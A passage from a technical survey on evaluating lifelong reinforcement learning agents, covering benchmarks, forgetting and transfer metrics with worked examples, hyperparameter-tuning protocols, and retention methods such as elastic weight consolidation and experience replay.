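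The number of tasks can change which agent looks best. *MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method that discourages changes to network weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The standard version accumulates these restrictions, while the online version lets old ones fade. On ten cooking tasks, the standard version scored 1.60 and the online version 1.55, where 1 is the best possible performance by a single cook. On a hundred tasks, they scored 0.23 and 1.45 respectively. A ten-task trial would have shown almost none of this difference, and most existing benchmarks have only about 5 to 15 tasks.

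### What the agent is told

Task identity and task boundaries are separate pieces of information. Task identity specifies which task the agent faces, so the agent can select the right behaviour. A boundary signal indicates only that something has changed, which may be enough to trigger consolidation. If an agent receives both, the experiment does not test whether it can recognise a familiar task or detect a change.

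The network's design can also reveal which task the agent is facing. In Continual World, each task has its own output layer, or "head", and the agent switches to the correct one. In MEAL, removing the separate heads cut performance to roughly a third for the three methods Tomilin and colleagues examined, while removing the task label from the input made almost no difference. Removing the label but keeping the heads therefore withholds very little information about the task's identity.

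Withholding the task's identity is fair only if the agent can infer the task another way. If a robot sees the same kitchen whether it should fetch the mug or the keys, and nobody tells it which, a wrong choice doesn't prove that it has forgotten anything. Meinert and colleagues distinguish this kind of confusion from forgetting. Testing the agent with and without the task label helps separate the two, because if the label restores performance, the agent had retained the skill.

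### Evaluation blocks and budgets

During an evaluation block, the tester freezes the agent and measures its performance on every task, including those it has not yet encountered. The first block comes before any learning, to provide a baseline for measuring jumpstart, the improvement on a new task before training on it. Later blocks show how each stretch of learning changed performance on every other task. The safest method is to test a copy of the agent and then discard the copy, so that nothing it stores during the test affects the rest of the agent's lifetime.

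Testing only at the end of each block can miss a temporary loss. Meinert and colleagues describe a "stability gap", in which performance on old tasks drops sharply when new training begins and later recovers. A few tests early in each block would detect it. Tests run with learning frozen cannot measure relearning, so the tester must also record the agent's rewards while it learns.

Long sequences require many tests. Ten tasks with one learning block each need 11 evaluation blocks and 110 task tests, while a hundred tasks need 10,100 task tests. The tester can reduce this number by testing a random sample of old tasks after most blocks and the full set only occasionally.

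The plan should also limit memory and computation, since an agent could otherwise avoid forgetting by storing everything. The limits should cover the network's size, stored experience and computation per step, including any work between tasks. *CRoSS* (2026), a suite of simulated robot tasks, includes a reaching test with stores of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 past experiences. Varying the limit shows how much extra memory improves retention. Baker and colleagues did not measure computation in their evaluations and recommend doing so.

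### What each comparison agent shows

Comparing the lifelong agent with one that starts from scratch on each new task shows whether earlier learning helped. Both agents should have the same network architecture and training time. If the fresh agent learns a new task, such as finding keys, faster than the lifelong agent does, earlier learning has hurt the lifelong agent on that task.

Plain fine-tuning means training one network on each task in turn, with no protection for old knowledge. It shows how much forgetting the sequence causes. If fine-tuning retains everything, the sequence is too easy to show that a retention method works. Large pretrained models that control robots from images and instructions, for example, can forget very little under fine-tuning. In MEAL, by contrast, fine-tuning ended with an average score of 0.05 on the easiest kitchens, compared with 1.75 for the best method.

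A single-task expert trains on one task, with as much total experience as the lifelong agent gets on that task. In a condensed lifetime, where each task has just one block, it is the same as the agent trained from scratch. In a dispersed lifetime the two differ, because the expert continues from its first mug block to its second and third with nothing in between. Comparing the lifelong agent with the expert then shows how much the interruptions hurt performance or the other tasks improved it.

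Joint training gives one agent access to all the tasks throughout training. It shows whether the network can handle the whole set when order is not a problem. The agent's performance is not a guaranteed upper limit, since tasks can still interfere with each other and rewards on different scales can make joint training harder.

These comparisons are most informative together. Suppose the lifelong robot finds the mug 60% of the time at the end of its life, compared with 20% for fine-tuning, 90% for the single-task expert and 65% for joint training. With its retention method, the robot scores 40 points higher than fine-tuning. It is still 30 points behind the expert, but joint training is 25 points behind too, so most of the shortfall probably comes from fitting all the tasks into one network. If joint training had reached 88%, learning the tasks one after another would be the more likely cause.

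Before the full trial, the tester should check that each task is learnable in isolation. In CRoSS, agents could solve every task in the reaching benchmark when they trained on each one separately, but their accuracy fell progressively when they trained on the tasks in sequence. Without the separate training results, the fall in accuracy could mean that the tasks were too hard.

### What the main benchmarks can test

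The benchmarks differ most in how much control they give the tester and in whether the agent's actions have lasting consequences.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Steps per task | Does the world reset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual World | 10 robot-arm tasks; the full version repeats them once | 1 million per block | Every episode |
| CORA | Sets from four environments, each repeated in cycles | Differs by set | Every episode |
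| L2Explorer | Defined by the tester in a 3D world | Chosen by the tester | Yes; each reset can build a new world |
| Jelly Bean World (reward-swap version) | Two alternating reward rules in an endless grid | 150,000 between swaps | No |
| CT-graph | One for each possible goal in a branching tree | Chosen by the tester | Every episode |
| MEAL | Up to 100 generated kitchens | 100 million | Every episode |

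Continual World is good for measuring retention and forward transfer, and its second pass through the ten tasks can also test relearning. It is a weak test of selectivity because its tasks rarely harm each other and its standard version gives the agent the identity of the current task.

Consecutive tasks can also conflict physically, because each puts its own objects in front of the same arm. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) introduces Continual Bench, which places six similar tasks in different parts of one shared world. The same physical rules hold throughout, so a single model of the world can in principle serve every task. Continual Bench is therefore a better choice for agents that plan with such a model.

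CORA repeats its whole task sequence several times, so it can show both forgetting and relearning. Its task sets come from Atari games, Procgen's generated games, the dungeon game NetHack and simulated household chores. The Atari set is a poor test of transfer because, as Wołczyk and colleagues point out, those games have little meaningful overlap. In the household set, the agent receives the current goal, so that set cannot test whether the agent can work out the goal itself.

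L2Explorer gives the tester much more control. A text specification sets the objects, their rewards, the lighting and how the agent moves, so two tasks can differ in just one respect. This suits tests of selective transfer, including those in which tasks change gradually. But results from two teams are comparable only if both use the same specifications.

The CT-graph, or configurable tree graph, is even simpler. The agent follows a branching path to a reward at one end point, and moving the reward creates a new task. Goals on neighbouring branches share most of the route, so the tester knows exactly how the tasks are related. This helps diagnose a method, but provides little evidence of how well it handles rich images or physical objects.

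MEAL is the best of these for long lifetimes. Its generated kitchens can also repeat, and a separate test changes the agent's cooking partner instead of the kitchen. *A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas, 2025) has agents learn to navigate video-game scenes from recorded data. It covers forgetting, adaptation and memory use. Because the data are fixed, it cannot test whether an agent can get the experience it needs by exploring.

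### Resets that erase consequences

If the household robot breaks the mug and the next episode supplies a new one, its carelessness spoils only one search. Meinert and colleagues point out that resets can also replenish resources and get an agent out of a bad position. An agent that isn't told about a reset may find a stable world inconsistent, for example when a used-up resource suddenly returns.

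Jelly Bean World avoids this. The agent collects coloured items in an endless grid, and in the version in the table, some items switch between a reward of −1 and +2. Nothing resets when the rewards change. However, reward per step measures how well the agent adapts without isolating what it has retained, because a good score after a change may come from an old skill or from fast relearning.

More recent worlds without ordinary resets have similar trade-offs. Meinert and colleagues describe Forager as a small, configurable grid world with hidden reward changes, and AgarCL as a richer game with opponents. When the agent dies in AgarCL, it reappears, but the world continues. The researchers also propose their own benchmark, in which food does not grow back, so an agent that stays in an exhausted area eventually loses reward as its resources run low. They have not yet set a suitable trial length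 or compared agents on it.

A sensible compromise is to use a resettable benchmark to diagnose retention and transfer, then run a continuous trial if the deployed agent can't be reset after a mistake.

### Tuning on the lifetime under test

Before training, designers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update changes the network. They usually try many combinations over the full trial and report the best. Continual World, for example, chose settings that maximised average performance at the end of the sequence. This can be a fair way to compare methods in a simulator if each gets the same tuning effort. But it is poor evidence of how an agent with only one life would perform, because the designer has already used information from that life's future.

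Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, tested a stricter rule that lets the designer tune settings during only the first k percent of the agent's lifetime and then keeps them fixed. The main experiments used DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning.

In one test, the agent moved a paddle to catch falling objects, and two entries in its observations swapped places every 10,000 steps. The lifetime was 10 million steps, of which the designers could use 100,000 for tuning. The agents chosen this way did well at first, but their performance collapsed after the tuning period. The same happened when balancing a pole on a cart, a task that never changed, so future tasks missed during tuning cannot be the only cause.

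This is probably because short trials favour fast learning. In the catching game, tuning on 1% of the lifetime selected a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on all of it selected 0.0001. In Jelly Bean World, even tuning on 20% of a 1.5-million-step lifetime produced agents that started better but did worse overall. Performance in the first two tests improved as Mesbahi and colleagues allowed more tuning.

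The amount of hidden experience can be very large. Their ranges of settings for DQN in the catching game allow 960 combinations, so trying each one once over a full lifetime of 10 million steps would take 9.6 billion steps.

Someone deploying a real agent cannot prepare for changes that have not happened yet, so the 1% rule is realistic even if it seems too harsh. Several methods for preserving plasticity did much better under the rule. Mesbahi and colleagues made the broader case against the usual practice in a 2025 version of the paper, *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*.

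If the builder can run realistic simulations, another fair option is to tune on separate lifetimes with different tasks and random seeds. Meinert and colleagues recommend publishing the trial's rules and length in advance, keeping the evaluation seeds hidden during development, and releasing them with the results. Every comparison agent should get the same tuning budget as the candidate.

### How many lifetimes to run

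Two copies of the same agent can perform very differently over a lifetime because one happens to find a reward early. In one of CRoSS's reaching tests, success depended strongly on luck during exploration. In such cases, a single lifetime is weak evidence about the method, however many steps it contains.

Baker and colleagues recommend at least 11 lifetimes. They want to detect an error of one standard deviation in the estimated average score, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing an error that large. The usual formula, assuming normally distributed scores, gives

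n = (1.96 + 1.28)² ≈ 10.5,

which rounds up to 11. They add that this is probably too few. Halving the error to half a standard deviation would require about 42 lifetimes. These figures concern the average for one agent. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation between two equally variable agents would take about 21 lifetimes each.

Each lifetime must start with an untrained copy of the agent, because carrying one agent through 11 trials would create one longer lifetime rather than 11 independent ones. If a few extreme results dominate the average, Baker and colleagues suggest counting how many lifetimes pass a fixed threshold instead.

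Tomilin and colleagues used five runs, while Wołczyk and colleagues usually used 20. One 20-task lifetime in Continual World takes about 100 hours on an eight-core machine, so 20 runs take roughly 2,000 machine-hours per method. Training on 100 MEAL tasks takes a little over three hours on one high-end graphics processor, so 11 such lifetimes would take about 37 hours.

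## Calculating retention and transfer scores

At the end of an agent's lifetime, the tester has a table of results with a row for each evaluation block and a column for each task. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) calculated forward and backward transfer scores from such a table, and many later scores require little other data.

The table below shows invented success rates for an agent that trains once on each of three tasks, in the order A, B, C.

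| When tested | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | .10 | .10 | .10 |
| After A | .80 | .30 | .10 |
| After B | .60 | .90 | .20 |
| After C | .64 | .72 | .70 |

In the formulas, P(n, i) is the success rate on task i after the nth learning block, P(0, i) is the rate before any training, and N is the number of tasks.

### Average performance and retention

The simplest score is final average performance,

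(1/N) Σᵢ P(N, i),

which here is (.64 + .72 + .70) / 3 = .69. An agent that learned every task to .69 and forgot nothing would get the same result, so the tester also needs a measure of forgetting.

Continual World defines forgetting on a task as the drop from the end of its training to the end of the lifetime. If the agent learns task i in block i, this is

Fᵢ = P(i, i) − P(N, i).

Forgetting is .80 − .64 = .16 on A and .90 − .72 = .18 on B. It is zero on C because the lifetime ends right after C.

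Researchers summarise such figures in different ways. Wołczyk and colleagues average over all the tasks, including the last, which gives .11. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, subtract the earlier result from the final one and average over the earlier tasks only, which gives a score they call backward transfer, here −.17. *CORA* (2021) measures the drop from the best earlier result, divides it by the best result on that task in the whole run, and multiplies by ten, which turns the loss on A into 2.0. These numbers all describe the same agent, so a forgetting score is hard to interpret without its formula.

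New, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Lifelong Learning Metrics*, define the five scores of the DARPA programme's suite, and Baker and colleagues give pseudo-code for them. The suite's retention score is performance maintenance. After each block, the tester takes every task that the agent has learned but did not practise in that block, and calculates

P(n, i) − P(mᵢ, i),

where mᵢ is the most recent block that trained task i. Performance maintenance is the average of these differences. For A they are −.20 after B and −.16 after C, and for B the only one is −.18, so the score is −.18. The suite uses a 100-point scale, on which this would be about −18.

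Performance maintenance uses every test, so a loss halfway through the lifetime counts even if the agent later recovers. But the baseline changes each time the agent trains on a task again. Suppose the agent first learns A to .80, forgets it, relearns it only to .50 and then stays at .50. The later tests count as perfect maintenance, although the agent has become worse at learning A. Comparing them with the best earlier result, as CORA does, would reveal the decline. New and colleagues add that in long lifetimes the score tends towards zero once the agent has stopped improving.

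The suite measures backward transfer one block at a time, as the ratio of the results on an old task after and before the agent learns another:

BT = P(n, i) / P(n − 1, i).

The ratio is .60 / .80 = .75 from B to A, .64 / .60 = 1.07 from C to A, and .72 / .90 = .80 from C to B. The average is .87. A value above 1 suggests that new learning helped, but the 1.07 reflects only a partial recovery. Training on C recovered a fifth of what the agent had lost on task A while learning B, and the score on A is still .16 below its peak.

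### Two kinds of forward transfer

The DARPA suite measures forward transfer as a jumpstart. It divides the result on an unlearned task after a learning block by the result before that block:

FT = P(n, i) / P(n − 1, i).

Training on A raises B from .10 to .30, so the jumpstart from A to B is 3. It is 1 from A to C and 2 from B to C. Baker and colleagues write that they compute the score only for the first two tasks in a sequence, which would give 3 for this lifetime, but their pseudo-code covers all three pairs and gives an average of 2. Their pseudo-code for backward transfer also starts at the second block without marking the first task as learned, so copying it literally would lose both figures for A.

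CORA's version, "zero-shot forward transfer", subtracts the untrained agent's result instead of dividing by it. CORA uses this measure to avoid training a separate agent on each task for comparison, which would roughly double the computation.

A jumpstart measures transfer only at the moment before training starts. New and colleagues warn that it depends heavily on the agent's initial performance and is uninformative if the earlier block was too short for the agent to learn anything worth transferring.

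Continual World instead measures the whole learning period:

FTᵢ = (AUCᵢ − AUCᵢᵇ) / (1 − AUCᵢᵇ).

AUCᵢ is the agent's average success rate while learning task i, computed as the area under its learning curve divided by the length of the block. AUCᵢᵇ is the same quantity for an agent that starts from scratch. The denominator is the largest possible improvement over that baseline, so the highest possible score is 1.

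Suppose a fresh agent averages .50 while learning B and the lifelong agent averages .45. The score is −.05 / .50 = −.10. The lifelong agent started three times as high but learned more slowly overall, perhaps because behavior learned on earlier tasks limited its exploration. Conversely, one DARPA classification system, designed to adapt quickly once it had data from a new task, learned faster than its single-task expert but had a jumpstart of exactly 1.

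The area-based score becomes unstable on easy tasks. If the fresh agent averages .95 and the lifelong agent .90, a gap of only .05 produces a score of −1.0. If the fresh agent averages 1, the formula divides by zero, so Wołczyk and colleagues avoid tasks that easy.

Pan and colleagues describe the area-based comparison as the usual one in benchmarks, but other formulas share its name. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides the difference between the lifelong and single-task agents' areas by one minus the lifelong agent's area. *ARROW* (2026) divides the difference by the single-task performance, while *Building a Subspace of Policies for Scalable Continual Learning* (2022) uses the difference in performance after training without dividing it. If the lifelong agent's performance is .90 and the single-task agent's is .80, Continual World's formula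 gives .50 and these three give 1.0, .125 and .10, respectively. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists separate definitions for robotic and non-robotic work.

### Ratios and contrasts

Ratios are easy to read but exaggerate gains from a very low start. An agent that goes from .01 to .05 has a jumpstart of 5, while one that goes from .50 to .90 has a jumpstart of only 1.8, although it gained ten times as much. If the starting result is zero, the ratio is undefined.

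New and colleagues therefore offer the contrast,

(a − b) / (a + b),

where a is the later result and b the earlier one. It lies between −1 and 1 for non-negative results, and no change gives 0. The jumpstart from A to B becomes (.30 − .10) / (.30 + .10) = .50. Baker and colleagues reported ratios because they found contrasts harder to interpret, though their pseudo-code for both kinds of transfer prints the contrast.

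The contrast limits the problem with low starts but does not remove it. If r is the ratio, the contrast equals (r − 1) / (r + 1), so the ratio and the contrast rank any two changes in the same order. A rise from .01 to .05 still scores higher (.67) than a rise from .50 to .90 (.29). Any improvement from exactly zero gets the maximum contrast of 1, however small it is.

However, contrasts are safer to average than ratios. If one task rises from .20 to .40 and another falls from .40 to .20, the ratios are 2 and .5, which average 1.25 and suggest positive transfer. The contrasts are .33 and −.33, which average zero. A tester who reports average ratios should also report the individual values.

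Before calculating any of its scores, the DARPA suite prepares the data in three steps:

1. It smooths each learning curve with a moving average over 20% of the block or 100 learning experiences, whichever is shorter.
2. It finds the 10th and 90th percentiles of the results on each task, pooling the lifelong agent with the single-task expert, and moves anything outside that range to the nearest limit.
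3. It rescales the results to run from 1 to 101, so that no denominator is zero.

Rescaling also puts negative rewards on a positive scale so they can be used in ratios. But the ratios still exaggerate gains from a low start. If success rates of 0 and 1 become 1 and 101, a rise from 0 to .10 gives a ratio of 11, while a rise from .10 to .30 gives 2.8. Replacing the expert can also change the lifelong agent's transfer scores, even if the agent's behaviour stays the same, because the percentiles include the expert's results. Reports should always give the original success rates alongside the rescaled scores.

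### Comparison with a single-task expert

Relative performance compares the agent's total reward, or another performance measure, with that of a single-task expert over the same amount of practice on a task:

RP = (sum of the agent's results while learning) / (sum of the expert's results while learning).

With the averages above, the agent's relative performance on B is .45 / .50 = .90. Baker and colleagues consider relative performance their most robust measure. It requires learning curves but no evaluation blocks.

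The task sequence determines what relative performance measures. In a condensed lifetime, each task has only one block, so the agent finishes practising task A before it meets any later task that could make it forget A. Relative performance then measures how earlier tasks affected the learning of later ones, but not forgetting. In a dispersed lifetime, forgetting A lowers the score because the agent starts its second block of A badly.

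Sample efficiency combines the level an agent reaches with the time it takes to get there:

SE = (agent's peak / expert's peak) × (expert's time to peak / agent's time to peak).

The peak is the highest point of the smoothed learning curve, and the time is the number of learning experiences needed to reach it. If both agents peak at .90 on B, but the expert takes 60 practice rounds to get there and the lifelong agent takes 80, the score is (.90 / .90) × (60 / 80) = .75.

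Multiplying the two parts can give a poor agent a good score. An agent that stalls at .45 after 15 rounds scores .5 × 4 = 2, twice the score of an expert that reaches .90 after 60. New and colleagues restrict the score to tasks on which performance levels off, but this doesn't exclude the agent, because its performance levels off at .45. Noise is another problem, because a flat but noisy curve can peak anywhere along the flat part. It is therefore better to report the two parts separately.

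An agent shows the quality in question if it scores above the pass mark:

| DARPA score | Pass mark | Invented agent |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | 0 | −.18 |
| Forward transfer, as a ratio | 1 | 2.0 |
| Backward transfer, as a ratio | 1 | .87 |
| Relative performance (task B) | 1 | .90 |
| Sample efficiency (task B) | 1 | .75 |

For contrasts the pass mark is 0. The invented agent passes only on forward transfer, although its final average is a respectable .69. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the pass marks set a standard of perfection and can penalise systems too heavily. The marks also assume that tasks can help each other. *ARROW* treats zero on its own forward-transfer formula as the best result to expect when tasks are unrelated. That zero corresponds to a ratio of 1, so a ratio of exactly 1 on such tasks does not indicate a fault in the agent.

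Baker and colleagues count relative performance and sample efficiency as measures of scalability, but neither accounts for memory or computing time. An appendix describes a rough measure, cost overhead, which divides the time per learning experience in a multi-task lifetime by the time per experience for a single-task expert. A value of 1.5 means that each experience takes 50% longer than it does for the expert. These times include the simulator's computation as well as the agent's, and do not separate learning from testing. Baker and colleagues also tried scoring how quickly a system recovers after a change, but abandoned the score because it was too noisy.

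### Agents that have nothing to forget

Backward transfer can make a poor learner look good, because an agent that never learned a task cannot forget it. Lillo and Cheney compared TeLAPA, which stores an archive of varied policies for each task, with several other methods on a set of small grid-world tasks. With the tasks in reverse order, TeLAPA had learned 70% of them to a competent level by the end of their training, while a baseline labelled DFF had learned only 6%. Yet DFF had a much better backward transfer score, −.02 compared with −.41 for TeLAPA.

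Lillo and Cheney suggest three further measures, which use a separate standard for each task. An agent is competent at a task if its success rate is at least 90% of the average best rate of agents trained from scratch. The standard has a minimum so that it is never trivially low.

- Coverage is the share of tasks on which the agent was competent straight after training.
- Normalised backward transfer is the average proportional change on those tasks by the end of the lifetime.
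- Threshold retention is the share of all tasks on which the agent is competent at the end.

If agents trained from scratch reach .80 on A, .90 on B and .75 on C in the invented example, the standards are .72, .81 and .675. The lifelong agent meets all three after training, so its coverage is 1. At the end it meets only the standard for C, so its threshold retention is one third. The proportional changes are −20% on A, −20% on B and zero on C, an average of −13%. The final average of .69 does not show that two of the three skills have fallen below standard.

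Methods can still rank differently on these measures. In the reverse-order test, TeLAPA's threshold retention was .24, double DFF's .12, but a simple method that stored and reused one policy per task reached .31. TeLAPA was better at learning tasks and relearning them quickly, while the simple method kept more of them usable.

A method can also guarantee zero forgetting if it stores the parameters learned for each task and is always given the task's identity. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves most methods out of its forgetting table for this reason. Testers learn more about such methods by measuring how fast memory grows and what happens when the agent has to identify the task itself.

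### Losses between tests

Testing only at the end of each block can miss the stability gap, a temporary drop in performance on old tasks when training on a new one begins. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this gap in reinforcement learning by frequently testing agents on past tasks. The drops were substantial, and recovery was sometimes only partial. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) had already found such drops on seven continual-learning benchmarks, with larger drops when successive tasks were less alike.

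*ARROW* uses two scores designed to catch these losses. Average minimum accuracy takes the lowest result on each earlier task since its training ended and averages these minimums. After k tasks, worst-case accuracy combines this with performance on the current task:

WC = (1/k) × current result + (1 − 1/k) × average minimum.

If the invented agent is tested only at the end of each block, its minimums are .60 on A and .72 on B, an average of .66. Its worst-case accuracy is .70 / 3 + (2/3) × .66 = .67. Suppose that more frequent tests show A falling to .20 and B to .50 early in the training on C. The average minimum is then .35 and worst-case accuracy is .47, although the scores in the original table are the same. Someone who relies on the agent while it is learning should care more about the lower figure. But a minimum over noisy tests falls as the number of tests rises, so all agents in a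 comparison must be tested on the same schedule.

Scores that depend on task order also become harder to interpret when tasks repeat. If the sequence is A, B, A, B, the effect of B on A is backward transfer for the first A block and forward transfer for the second. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) therefore doesn't separate the two in its summary figures. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) points out that forward transfer and forgetting are not well defined when task boundaries are blurred. Reward over time is then a safer main score.

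### Testing selectivity and interaction

None of these scores directly measures selective transfer, because an agent that reuses everything it knows can also get a high jumpstart from the mug task to the keys task. To measure selectivity, the tester has to vary what prior knowledge the agent should leave out when it learns the new task.

The simplest way is to give copies of the same untrained agent different histories before the same new task. The following invented figures are area-based forward transfer to the keys task:

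| History before the keys task | Selective agent | Indiscriminate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mug (related) | .20 | .20 |
| Laundry (unrelated) | .00 | −.15 |
| Mug, then laundry | .19 | .04 |

The two agents would score the same if tested with only the related history. The mixed history is the most informative because the selective agent keeps nearly all the benefit of the mug task despite also having learned to sort laundry. A low score on the mixed history could mean that the agent selects poorly or that it forgot the mug task while learning the laundry task. Testing the mug skill just before the keys task begins helps distinguish these causes. If the skill is intact, poor selection is more likely. Reversing the order of the mug and laundry tasks provides another check.

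Published studies have made parts of this comparison. In CORA's NetHack tasks, transfer was considerable among the first five, which all involved crossing rooms, and weaker for later ones. In *Lifelong Learning using Eigentasks*, Raghavan, Hostetler and colleagues (2020) found positive transfer in StarCraft II when a new task was of the same type as an old one. Both results show that related experience helps. Showing that transfer is selective would also require testing agents with a mixed history and finding that the irrelevant experience does no harm.

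Wołczyk and colleagues provide a useful reference value for forward transfer over longer sequences. For each task, they take the highest forward transfer that fine-tuning achieved from any one earlier task, then average these values over the sequence, counting the first task as zero. Their 20-task sequence gives .46. An agent that scores well below this is failing to use knowledge it could have gained from a single well-chosen earlier task. Combining knowledge from several tasks could raise the score above .46. The reference value is imperfect, since even transfer from a task to itself was sometimes small, mainly because the experiment emptied the store of past experience between tasks.

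Interaction needs a different experiment, in which the tester switches components off. Suppose an agent has one component for retention and another for transfer. The tester runs four versions and calculates

interaction = both − retention only − transfer only + neither,

using the same overall score for each version. If the final averages are .69 with both, .50 with retention only, .48 with transfer only and .40 with neither, the interaction is .11. The components add .10 and .08 separately but .29 together, so each makes the other more useful. A result of zero would mean that their benefits simply add up, and a negative one that they overlap or get in each other's way.

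Removing one component from the full agent requires fewer runs, but shows only how much that component contributes when the other is present. Baker and colleagues report that a StarCraft II team added change detection and memory compression separately to the same base system. The experiment had no version with both, so it cannot show how the two interact. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Sur, Faber and colleagues, 2022) presents a framework for comparing different combinations of components on the same StarCraft II tasks, which makes the complete experiment easier to run.

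The full comparison requires many lifetimes. If the four versions have equally variable and independent results, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of one version's average score. Estimating the interaction as precisely as 11 lifetimes estimate one agent's average would therefore take 44 lifetimes per version, or 176 in total. Giving all four versions the same task orders and random seeds can reduce this number. The tester should also tune each version separately, since settings chosen for the full agent may make the others perform worse.

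### The minimum to report

A report on a lifelong agent should contain at least these figures, with the number of lifetimes and the spread across them:

- The full table of results for every task at every test, including the test before training. From this, readers can calculate forgetting, jumpstarts and backward transfer by whichever formula they prefer.
- The final average and the final result on the worst task.
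- Coverage and threshold retention, with the standard for each task.
- The lowest result on each old task since its training ended, and how often the tests took place.
- Area-based forward transfer and relative performance, with the learning curves of the lifelong agent and its comparison agents.
- Memory and computation per step at the start and end of the lifetime. Pan and colleagues find no standard measure of scalability, so the raw quantities are more useful than a single score.
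- For a claim of selective transfer, the results after related, unrelated and mixed histories.
- For a claim that retention and transfer work together, the results of all four versions of the agent.

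## Retaining knowledge while staying able to learn

Designers have three main ways to limit how much the household robot forgets about finding the mug when it learns to find the keys. They can penalise changes to the weights that matter for the mug search, keep rehearsing that search while the robot learns the new one, or give each task its own parameters. Each method takes extra memory or computation, or limits how much the network can change. If the network can change too little, the robot stops learning new skills, even though it keeps its old ones.

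### Penalising changes to important weights

Large networks usually have many settings of their weights that perform a task equally well. A good setting for the keys therefore probably exists close to the one the robot already has for the mug. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, search for it with elastic weight consolidation (EWC). After learning task A, the network learns task B by minimising

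L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)².

- L_B(θ) is the ordinary loss on task B. Minimising it alone would be plain fine-tuning.
- θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θ*ᵢ is its value at the end of task A. The squared difference acts like a spring that pulls the weight back.
- Fᵢ is the stiffness of that spring. It estimates how much weight i matters to task A.
- λ sets how much task A counts relative to task B.

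Suppose λ is 10 and two weights each move by 0.5. If the first has an importance of 4, moving it adds 5 × 4 × 0.25 = 5 to the loss. If the second has an importance of 0.01, moving it adds only 0.0125. Training will therefore change the second weight rather than the first where possible.

The importance values come from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities respond to a small change in each weight. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) describes the usual calculation, which squares the gradient of the log-likelihood for each sample and averages the results. In the paper's image-classification experiments, 200 samples were enough. For a policy, the likelihood is the probability of the action the agent took.

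The squared penalty has a Bayesian justification. The data from task A give a probability distribution over the weights, which serves as the prior for task B. This distribution is too complex to compute exactly, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on θ*ᵢ and narrower where Fᵢ is larger. The negative logarithm of a bell curve is a squared distance from its centre, which gives the penalty.

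The main reinforcement-learning test in the EWC paper used sets of ten Atari games, chosen from 19 that a standard DQN agent could play at human level. The agent met the games in random order and returned to some of them. Scores were scaled so that random play earned 0 and human-level play or better earned 1, which made the highest possible total 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the agent learned several games, though it did not match ten separate networks. The full system also had a module that recognised the current game, a separate store of recent experience for each game, and some game-specific parameters, so the result does not show what the EWC penalty could achieve alone.

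EWC can underestimate a weight's importance, which it estimates using Fisher information. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise that spared the weights with high Fisher values did less harm than uniform noise, so the estimate is informative. But noise confined to changes that, according to the estimate, should not have affected the output did just as much harm as the noise that spared weights with high Fisher values.

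The penalty is also hard to tune. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car on perpendicular parking, two kinds of diagonal parking and parallel parking, for 500,000 steps each, using PPO, an algorithm that learns only from experience its current policy has just produced. Without EWC, average backward transfer was −0.904, meaning success on earlier tasks fell by about 90 percentage points. The best of five EWC settings improved this only to −0.764. Raising λ from 1 to 10 did not reduce forgetting, and it halved the average jumpstart on the next task, from 0.062 to 0.031. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had used a λ of 400, but with a different algorithm and loss, so the values are not comparable and a designer has to find λ again for each agent.

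If EWC stores a separate penalty for every task, its memory use grows with each one. Kirkpatrick and colleagues point out that a sum of squared penalties is itself a squared penalty, so the designer can merge them and keep storage constant. The springs still grow stiffer as tasks accumulate. That is the likely reason why standard EWC fell so far behind the online version on MEAL's hundred cooking tasks. The online version multiplies the old importance values by a factor γ before adding the new ones:

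F_total ← γ F_total + F_new.

With γ = 0.5, an importance value from five tasks ago has shrunk to about 3% of its original size. The network regains some ability to change, but old skills gradually lose their protection.

### Replaying old experience

Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, introduced CLEAR, which mixes new experience with old and does not need to know which task is which. It works in four steps:

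1. The agent stores its observations, actions and rewards, together with the action probabilities and value estimates that its network gave at the time.
2. Half of each training batch comes from new experience and half from the store.
3. An off-policy correction adjusts for the fact that an older policy chose the stored actions.
4. Two cloning terms penalise the network for drifting away from its earlier outputs on the stored experience.

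The correction in step 3 weights each stored action by

ρ = min(ρ̄, π(a|h) / μ(a|h)),

where π(a|h) is the probability that the current policy would take action a in situation h, μ(a|h) is the probability under the old policy, and ρ̄ is a cap. If the old policy turned left with probability 0.5 and the current one would do so with probability 0.1, the stored turn counts for only a fifth as much. The cap stops an action that has become much more likely from dominating the update.

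The cloning terms are

Σₐ μ(a|h) log[μ(a|h) / π(a|h)] and (V(h) − V_old(h))².

The first grows as the current action probabilities move away from the old ones, and becomes very large if the network assigns almost no probability to an action it used to take often. The second grows as the current estimate of the situation's value moves away from the old estimate. Neither applies to new experience, so the agent can still learn new behaviour.

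Rolnick and colleagues tested CLEAR on three tasks in a simulated 3D world, training it on each in turn and repeating the cycle. The table gives the average score over all of training, so periods of forgetting lower it.

| Training method | Exploring | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| One network, all tasks together | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
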